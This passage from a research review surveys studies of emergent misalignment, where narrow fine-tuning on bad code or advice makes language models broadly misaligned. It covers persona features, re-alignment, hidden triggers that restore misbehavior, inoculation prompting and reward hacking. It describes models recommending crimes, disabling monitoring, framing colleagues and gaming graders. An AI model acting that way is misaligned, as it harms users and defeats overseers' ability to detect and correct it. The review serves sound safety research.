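Betley and colleagues ran two controls. Training on secure code did not produce the broad misbehavior. Training on the same insecure code largely avoided it when the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting such code, such as a lesson or a test of a security scanner. The effect therefore depended not only on the insecure code but also on whether the user had asked for it or was being misled.

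Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared how the two versions of the insecure-code data would change a Qwen model's weights. Gradients from the same version tended to point in similar directions, while gradients from different versions were often perpendicular or opposed. The opposition may be partly an artifact, because Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before comparing the gradients. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The result shows that the user's stated reason changes what the model learns from identical code, but it doesn't show that the two versions change the weights in opposite directions overall.

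### Finding the features that changed

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on subjects other than code could also cause misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

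The researchers tested the models on 44 questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Betley and colleagues used a looser standard, so the misalignment rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

To find what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle-layer activity as it processed pretraining text. This gave them a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They then worked in four steps:

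1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and calculated how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They ranked the features by that increase and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each feature in both directions, adding it to the original model to see whether misbehavior appeared and subtracting it from the misaligned models to see whether misbehavior stopped. They limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
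4. They interpreted the features that worked by reading the texts that activated them most strongly.

The steering step was needed because a feature can become more active without affecting behavior. For example, a feature that represents short sentences can become more active because the fine-tuned model writes shorter sentences.

Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the strongest was one the researchers called the *toxic persona*. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it was active on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the comparison from the well-behaved ones.

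Several of the other features involved sarcasm. One responded to long passages of satirical bad advice, another to sarcasm in reported speech, and a third to sarcastic fictional characters. In chat data, all three were most active when a user told the assistant to be sarcastic. This may help explain why these features are linked to wrong advice, since much of the confident but terrible advice on the internet is meant as a joke.

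The toxic persona feature's activity also served as an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the feature's activity rose substantially at just 5%, or about 300 bad examples, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored 0% too but had become more deceptive in other ways. However, the researchers already knew which feature to watch, and finding the right one for an unknown fault would be harder.

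### The case that pretraining created the persona

Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, because predicting a villain's next line requires some representation of how villains talk. Fine-tuning on bad advice then rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely. Making a malicious character more active does this, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely, such as recommending crimes.

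If this is right, fine-tuning amplifies a persona that pretraining created. The best evidence is that adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave before any training on the bad examples. The model could therefore already give malicious answers when that feature was active. At least for this behavior, OpenAI's safety training had suppressed the ability without removing it.

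Reinforcement learning provides further evidence. The researchers trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with rewards for wrong answers in four areas. Broad misalignment still appeared, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full example answer. It would be hard to teach a model a whole character this way, but much easier to select one it already has. References to a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

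The feature comparison is weaker evidence that fine-tuning created no new features. The dictionary was built from activity on pretraining text and stayed fixed, so it could show old features becoming more active but not new ones forming. But subtracting the old features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which suggests that those models were using them.

The word "persona" makes the change sound more uniform than it was. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehavior as any of the models.

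### Models without safety training

Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on *helpful-only* models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse. To make the helpful-only GPT-4o, OpenAI left refusals out of the training data and then rewarded the model for answering every request. Repeating the experiments on these models tests fairly directly what safety training contributed.

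Supervised fine-tuning on the same wrong answers made the safety-trained and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o misaligned to a similar degree. If safety training had removed the malicious persona, the safety-trained version should have been harder to misalign. The test may have missed a small difference, though, because 6,000 examples could be more than enough to misalign either version. Comparing the two after 100 or 500 examples would be a more sensitive test.

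In reinforcement learning, however, the helpful-only version of o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behavior matters more in reinforcement learning because the model generates the answers it learns from. Suppose a helpful-only model gives a malicious answer once in 50 attempts and a safety-trained model once in 5,000. In 10,000 attempts, the first produces 200 malicious answers that training can reward, and the second only two. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers supply the bad answers, so this difference disappears.

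This is what we would expect of a suppressed behavior. Making the behavior rarer helps when the model has to produce it before training can reinforce it, but not when the training data already contains examples of it. The size of the difference is uncertain because Wang and colleagues tested each model at the last point before too many of its answers became incoherent, so some models had more training than others. The helpful-only o3-mini also still refused some kinds of request.

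The helpful-only results also bear on Giordani's rival account, which holds that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away earlier training and returns the model to the way it behaved after pretraining. In one example, he measured how likely three versions of a Qwen model were to say they wished they could kill dangerous humans. The probabilities were similar for the pretrained and misaligned versions and much lower for the ordinary chat version. The title of a replication with GPT-4o, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, expresses a similar view. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model gave an odd but hardly malicious answer, saying that it would make kindness mandatory and build "empathy centers".

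The loss of refusal training can't fully explain the misalignment, because the helpful-only GPT-4o had little refusal training to lose and still became broadly misaligned. But that model had learned to act as a helpful assistant, and bad examples could have weakened this role too. The two accounts may therefore describe the same change, in which the assistant character weakens and other characters from pretraining become more active.

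### Persona features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature comparison on four open-weight models. They trained one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same field. Comparing the two copies canceled out changes that came only from the subject matter.

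Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in the misaligned copies. Features for refusal, empathy and identifying as an assistant became less active, as the erosion account predicts. Vetter and colleagues then chose 25 to 39 features in each model by reading their descriptions, and added these features one at a time to the well-behaved copies. The rates below come from eight open-ended questions, each asked 30 times.

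| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The steering figures are probably somewhat high, because each is the best result from many features and strengths tested on the same eight questions. But steering did not cause misalignment simply by disturbing the model. In the three models for which Vetter and colleagues report the comparison, random features from the same ranked lists averaged at most 0.2% misalignment, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

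The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, resembled GPT-4o's toxic persona and activated when users tried to switch an assistant into an "evil" mode. How much a feature's activity had risen did not predict how much misalignment it could cause.

Subtracting the features that best caused misbehavior did not always stop it. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, subtracting the strongest feature failed to repair the misaligned copies across subjects. Subtracting a different Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniacal declarations, lowered misalignment to about 1%. Adding a feature can show that it is enough to cause misbehavior, but only subtracting it tests whether the fine-tuned model depends on it. A model may contain several malicious characters, and fine-tuning might activate only some of them.

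Strengthening the features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. In Llama, boosting a feature for statements about being an assistant lowered misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. The assistant role was evidently still recoverable, much as refusals were after harmless fine-tuning.

To see where the persona features might have come from, Vetter and colleagues measured how strongly a million web documents activated them. The documents that activated them most strongly included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion posts. The models' developers haven't published the pretraining data, so it isn't publicly known whether the data included these pages.

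Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers cleaned them up and paired each with a suitable question. In Gemma 3, for example, the misalignment rate reached 4.6%, but 32% of the answers were incoherent. The researchers also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training on these raised the misalignment rate to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Training on similar material based on random documents led to a misalignment rate of 4.0%.

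Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role, and that artificial question-and-answer pairs do this efficiently. Text about a villain would not have the same effect, because it does not present the assistant as the villain. The result could also depend on some other property of machine-written text. Wang and colleagues likewise found that human-written data made the safety-trained GPT-4o misaligned only when it also made the model incoherent.

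### A shared direction, within limits

If fine-tuning draws on characters that already exist, models trained separately on different bad examples should change in similar ways. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported this in 2025. They averaged a misaligned model's activations during bad answers and during good ones, then subtracted the good average from the bad one to get a direction. Adding this direction to a well-behaved model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them less so. The directions from different models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, whereas two random directions in 5,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.01.

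Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether the same parts of the network produce the misalignment direction in models trained on different harmful data. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They then measured how far each of 368 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, moved the model's activity toward that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

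Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect. The shared heads from one copy could also partly replace those in another. This is good evidence of a common mechanism, although the test used only nine questions, and all three copies came from the same model and were trained on data in the same advice format.

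The format of the training data matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Olmo 3.1 32B on different kinds of data. The directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical copy's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction in the same copy raised it to 15.3%.

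Li and colleagues also rewrote some datasets without changing their content, for example by turning medical advice into a programming function that returned the same advice. Switching between the advice and code formats cut misalignment by about half on average. The shared direction may therefore be closer to "giving bad advice" than to general misalignment. In GPT-4o, however, the toxic persona feature was active after both bad advice and insecure code. As with the refusal direction, a difference in means can include unrelated properties, so differences in format could hide a smaller component that the two directions share. A hidden shared component would explain their low similarity, but not why removing the code direction made the medical model worse.

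Li and colleagues reject the persona account, concluding that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a generally evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the more a question's internal representation differed from the training data, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When they instead told the original models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08.

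The −0.73 probably overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each model. The models behind the −0.08 also differ widely, from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma. Still, the pattern is strong enough to count against a complete change of character, and it is compatible with a persona that becomes more active when a question resembles the bad training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern, in which misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice but less likely to write misleading summaries.

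### Could the breadth come from optimization?

Misalignment may spread because a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), later work by Soligo and colleagues found that the broad change is more stable and achieves a lower loss on the training data.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Let the strength of a model's bad medical advice be

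*y* = 3*b* + *n*

where *b* is a change that affects answers on every subject and *n* is a change that affects only medical ones. Both start at zero. Each training step changes *b* three times as much as *n*, because *b* has three times the effect on *y*. When *y* reaches 10, *b* is 3 and *n* is 1, so the broad change accounts for nine-tenths of the result. The training data contains only medical questions, so nothing discourages the model from getting worse on other subjects.

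Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training to look for narrow solutions, which would fit the bad data equally well but leave the model much better behaved elsewhere. They found none. They note that their schedules may not have led to meaningfully different solutions, so this is weak evidence that narrow ones are rare.

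*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the shift may be a by-product of training. The study compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning, using the first five tokens of random web pages as input. The average difference revealed the subject of the training data. Adding this difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice made it answer a request for a joke by talking about high-growth stocks. The researchers suspect overfitting, because every training example shared the same theme, and found that mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removed the trace. Narrow training can therefore shift a model's activations on unrelated text without involving a malicious persona.

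Askin and colleagues showed that misbehavior can also spread in a model that has never read about people. They trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first or last step in a sequence, and they arbitrarily called one "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned one for a single task and subject. The change spread to other tasks and subjects, especially to similar tasks.

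Optimization can spread a change broadly without anything like a villainous persona, but how far the change spreads also depends on pretraining. The spread was broader for tasks the model had learned well and, for a difficult task, when more of the pretraining data contained "misaligned" answers.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Optimization explains why training would favor a broad change, and a persona learned in pretraining could explain why such a change is so readily available (why *b* has a coefficient of 3 in the example rather than 0.3). The persona account also better explains the result of the educational control. The control's answers contained the same insecure code, so a theory based only on how easy the code is to learn cannot explain why the results differed. Positing a malicious character helps to predict insecure code when the user has not asked for it, but is unnecessary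 when the user has.

Reddy and colleagues found another link between insecure code and malice. They compared the gradients of insecure and secure code examples with those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. In a Mistral model, the insecure example's gradient was the more similar one 86.5% of the time (chance is 50%), but in a Qwen model the figure was only 60.4%. Because both models were already misaligned, the fine-tuning could have created the link. Finding an equally strong link in the models before fine-tuning would be better evidence that it came from pretraining.

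The most informative experiment would be to pretrain two models on the same text, except that one never sees malicious or deceitful characters, and then fine-tune both on the same bad advice until they fit it equally well. If misalignment spread equally far in both, the persona would not be needed to explain it. The persona account would be much stronger if the filtered model's misalignment stayed mostly within the subject of the bad advice. Vetter and colleagues say they could not afford a test of this kind. A cheaper test would be to block the persona features during fine-tuning and see whether misalignment still spreads without them.

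Either experiment would need to measure different kinds of misbehavior separately, as well as the overall rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in very different ways. A model without villains in its pretraining data might therefore misbehave as often as one with them, but by giving careless advice instead of malicious advice. Unless the researchers scored the two separately, that result would look like evidence against the persona account.

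## Whether a small corrective dataset repairs a misaligned model

If bad examples work by making an existing character more active, a few good examples might be enough to make it less active again. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this through *re-alignment*, which means fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples until it behaves well. They took a GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice.

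Both copies improved quickly. After 35 training steps of four examples each, the copy trained on secure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, and the copy trained on health advice 0.5%. The 0.1% was a single answer that the researchers considered ambiguous. The paper gives the number of examples as 120, but 35 steps of four makes 140.

The repair looked less complete on a wider set of tests, where every kind of misbehavior became rarer but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The copy trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on secure code reversed more of the original fine-tuning, while training on health advice mainly suppressed its effects on other subjects. They caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misbehavior as easily.

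### Corrections on unrelated subjects

A correction evidently does not have to match the original fault, since health advice has little to do with code. Askin and colleagues tested how far this holds in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing) to get 12 kinds of data. Each kind had 4,100 training prompts, all with both a good and a bad answer. They misaligned a copy of each model on the bad answers of each kind, then re-aligned every copy separately on the good answers of each kind, which gave 144 combinations per model.

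Most corrections brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts from 29 subject areas, whatever had caused it. This shows that corrections work across subjects and tasks. The experiment doesn't show that a few examples are enough, because the corrective datasets were as large as the harmful ones.

Good behavior also spread more easily than bad behavior when one model learned from another. An aligned teacher returned misaligned students almost to their original behavior, but a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest this may be because the students had already received extensive safety training.

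A correction can work even if it contains no advice. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) misaligned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, by training it to express unpopular tastes in art. They then tried four corrective datasets of 2,000 examples each:

- correct financial advice
- correct medical advice
- general-knowledge questions
- pairs of summaries, from which the model had to pick the one it had written

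The misalignment score was the average of four measures: TruthfulQA, the usual open-ended questions, and two based on scenarios in which the model could disable monitoring or frame a colleague. The average fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original GPT-4.1. Results varied more in two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B. Financial and medical advice generally worked best in both, but the repair was less complete in Seed-OSS-36B.

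Some repairs fail or do damage. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares several fine-tuning methods for making models unsafe and then safe again, and most of them only partly re-aligned Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In one case, re-aligning Llama with LoRA lowered its average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8. The study measures unsafe answers in general, so its models may not have had the same fault as the emergently misaligned ones. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), by contrast, a model returned to good behavior from every saved stage of its misalignment training.

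### The response-length objection

A repair can look faster than it is if the good examples differ from the bad ones in more than content. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even through the second round of risky advice.

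The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples can provide far more training than 40 short ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

With matched lengths, the model still re-aligned soon after the good training began, but its resistance to the second round of bad training clearly disappeared. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which says that rapid re-alignment largely disappeared after controlling for length. The study also covers only one model, so it is a good reason to control for length but not strong evidence that quick repair is an illusion.

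Epifano (2026) controlled for length more carefully in *Correct, Don't Delete*. He trained Qwen2.5-14B on an equal mix of bad medical advice and ordinary chats. Afterward, 28.5% of its answers to 56 general questions were misaligned. He then trained the model further on 1,712 examples of one of three kinds. The replacement answers to the original medical questions were within 25% of the length of the bad ones, and he chose the chats to match their lengths.

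| Further training | Misaligned answers afterward |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Correct answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Ordinary chats | 14.9% |

These are averages of three runs. Length cannot easily explain either the drop to 2.4% or the advantage over ordinary chats. But Epifano used many more examples than the 40 or 140 in the other experiments, so his results do not show how small a length-matched corrective dataset can be and still work.

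Replacing bad examples with good ones also led to less misalignment than deleting them. Epifano found a misalignment rate of 26.3% when he deleted half of the bad medical answers before the original training, and 14.1% when he replaced the same half with correct answers.

### Conditional misalignment

All of these studies tested repairs mainly with fixed sets of questions. A model can pass such a test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call this *conditional misalignment*.

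In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples with helpful and harmless answers. They asked each model eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and repeated each question 100 times. Then they asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a code template and write its answer as a Python string. They repeated the training three times for each setting.

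After training on 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o almost never gave a misaligned answer to the plain questions, and it did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. In the code format, it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The average rate over all eight was only 0.41%, or roughly 10 answers in 2,400, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The same pattern appeared with Alpaca in place of the chat data, and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

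Much more misbehavior remained when they mixed the good and bad examples together instead of training on them in turn. The table shows the share of misaligned answers in the code format:

| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

When a tenth of the training data was ordinary chat and the rest was insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions in the standard test. In every mixture with up to 90% insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to these questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

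The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad examples teach a model two things: a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency that depends on cues. A made-up example shows why a correction might fix only the first. Let the strength of the tendency be

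*y* = *u* + *ct*

where *t* is 1 for prompts that look like code and 0 for all others, and suppose that the model misbehaves when *y* is above 1. Training on insecure code raises *u* and *c* equally, because each adds the same amount to *y* when *t* = 1. If both reach 2, then *y* is 4 for code and 2 for ordinary chat, so the model misbehaves in both.

Good chat examples have *t* = 0, so they can lower *u* but not *c*. Once *u* is back to 0, the model behaves well in chat, but *y* is still 2 for code. Training on secure code would lower both *u* and *c*. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that secure code repaired insecure coding better than health advice did. Mixing may work so badly for the same reason, since the chat examples keep *u* low while the insecure code continues to raise *c*.

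The two tendencies are less separate in real models. After training on the 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o's rate in the code format was only 0.41%, far below the rates after mixed training, so the chat examples probably weakened the cue-dependent tendency too.

Dubiński and colleagues accept that these fixes are still useful, since they often eliminate misbehavior on ordinary prompts and can make it less common when a cue is present. But a developer who does not know about the bad data is unlikely to guess which cue to test, and so may wrongly conclude that the model is fixed.

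### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is a method of preventing emergent misalignment in which the developer deliberately ties the bad behavior to a cue. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad training example, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) argues that this works because the instruction already makes the bad answers more likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. If the instruction raises the probability of a bad answer from 1% to 50%, the loss on that answer, −ln *p*, drops from 4.6 to 0.7 before any training, which leaves much less loss for training to reduce. The paper acknowledges that the model may still learn to show the behavior when something in the prompt triggers it.

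In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The copies gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the instruction.

Any model might act maliciously when a prompt asks it to, so it is more worrying when harmless prompts have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same instruction. The model later gave misaligned answers under the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a copy trained on secure code did so.

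An instruction can trigger a behavior even when it means the opposite of the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model its name in the format of the 90 examples, it said Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the resulting model rarely or never said Hitler when it had no system prompt. It did so nearly every time with the training instruction, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Another inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

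The same weakness affects the control dataset that had seemed to avoid emergent misalignment, in which users gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues asked the standard questions in educational wording similar to the training data's. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which system prompts would act as triggers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activity just before its reply and compared it with the average activity on the inoculated training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. In the 14B model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. The measure could help developers find triggers they would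 not think of, but only if they know what the bad training data was. The correlation does not show that the similar activity causes the misbehavior.

Some kinds of training weaken the triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for wrong answers. Repeating the instruction after training produced misalignment 21.6% of the time when another model had written the answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, the harmless prompts that the researchers tried no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it from the same answers.

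### Chat training and agent tasks

Conditional misalignment has also appeared in training much closer to commercial practice. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on models that had learned *reward hacking*, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The models had also become misaligned in other ways. The researchers then gave them RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts.

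According to Dubiński and colleagues, this training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests. But on some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task on its own, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. A developer who tested only chat would have concluded that the repair had worked.

Tagade and colleagues' corrections did reduce misbehavior in two agentic scenarios from MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. The results may differ because the models learned to misbehave in different settings. GPT-4.1 had learned from answers about art, so an agentic scenario would not have resembled its bad training data. For a model that learned to cheat while carrying out tasks, the agentic setting itself could trigger the misbehavior. The corrections also differed, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether the training setting explains the results.

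Inoculation prompting cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, a much better result than the later supervised experiments would suggest. Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues point out that MacDiarmid's models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, both of which weakened triggers in the smaller experiments. MacDiarmid's tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so they could not detect misbehavior that depends on it.

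### What a fast repair shows

A fast repair is better evidence about the model's good behavior than about its bad behavior. Training on 140 examples of secure code is unlikely to teach a model to be a decent assistant on every subject, so GPT-4o must have kept most of that ability while the bad training suppressed it. Models that lose their refusals often keep most of it too.

We would expect a fast repair if fine-tuning switches between personas that already exist in the model, but other explanations predict one too. A small, recent change to the weights may be easy to reverse whatever it does. For instance, the bad training in Epifano's main experiment changed only a minimal LoRA adapter in one layer.

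Tagade and colleagues propose that misaligned models have a damaged assistant character rather than a coherent bad one. When they asked such models "Who are you?" 100 times, most of them gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code seemed to be an exception until they told it to reply as a Python string, which made its answers unstable too. Restoring a damaged character might take as few examples as switching off a malicious one. Tracking the toxic persona feature at each step of re-alignment would help distinguish these accounts, especially if researchers also tested whether holding that feature at its misaligned level prevented the repair.

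Epifano's results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the persona account, in which any good example can restore the assistant persona. Ordinary chats should then have worked about as well as medical corrections, but they left six times as much misalignment, possibly because half of the original training data consisted of similar chats. The model may have already learned to behave well in such chats while giving bad advice elsewhere, so training on more of them corrected little.

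Epifano leaves open whether his corrections removed the malicious behavior or only suppressed it, and he did not test for conditional misalignment. A stronger test would rewrite the standard questions to match the format and subject of the bad training data, then add a relearning test.

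## Attempts to delete a behavior instead of suppressing it

Corrective training can make a misaligned model behave well, but good behavior doesn't show whether the mechanism behind the misbehavior is gone. Some researchers have therefore targeted the mechanism directly by blocking internal features during fine-tuning, editing weights afterward, training a new network on an old one's outputs, and filtering the text a model learns from in the first place.

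### Blocking persona features during fine-tuning

If persona features drive emergent misalignment, a developer might prevent it by stopping those features from growing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in *BLOCK-EM*. They first fine-tuned a copy on bad financial advice and used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of 32 to find features whose activity had changed. They kept 20 features that made the original model misbehave when steered one way and made the misaligned copy behave better when steered the opposite way.

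They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × penalty

penalty = average of Σ*ₖ* max(0, *zₖ* − *bₖ*)²

Here *zₖ* is the activity of feature *k* in the model being trained, *bₖ* is its activity in a frozen copy of the original, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. For features that misalignment weakens, *zₖ* and *bₖ* are swapped. If a feature starts at 2, it adds 9 to the penalty when training raises it to 5 and nothing when training lowers it to 1. The penalty keeps the feature from rising but does not delete it, so this method could only suppress the persona.

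Without the penalty, one pass through the financial data made 40% of the model's answers to general questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, giving about 3% misalignment with little extra incoherence. The model still learned to give bad financial advice. Penalizing the same 20 features also worked for other subjects. Across six kinds of bad training data, one setting of the penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93%.

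When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They considered three explanations:

- The features' meanings had drifted as the model changed, so the penalty no longer applied to the right things.
- The 20 features did not cover every direction in layer 20 that could produce misalignment, and training had found others.
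- The layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not reach, had learned to produce the misbehavior themselves.

The evidence against feature drift is fairly weak. The autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations accurately late in training, but a feature could change roles without making the reconstruction worse.

Two tests count against the third explanation. In the first, the researchers froze every layer after layer 20 and misalignment still returned, so it did not require changes in those layers. In the second, they replaced the relapsed model's layer-20 activity with the original model's at each word it wrote. The misalignment disappeared, although the later layers kept their new weights. Because this patch replaces everything at layer 20, it shows that the signal arises there or earlier, but not which directions carry it.

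The best evidence for the second explanation came from repeating the search for features. The relapsed model had a new set of layer-20 features that could steer misbehavior, and penalizing both sets together kept misalignment lower during long training. Training had evidently produced another representation of much the same thing. A developer could keep penalizing more features, but nobody knows how many would be needed.

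### Removing a whole persona subspace

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a set of directions outright rather than penalizing individual features. To find the directions in Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected how the prompt had described the speaker.

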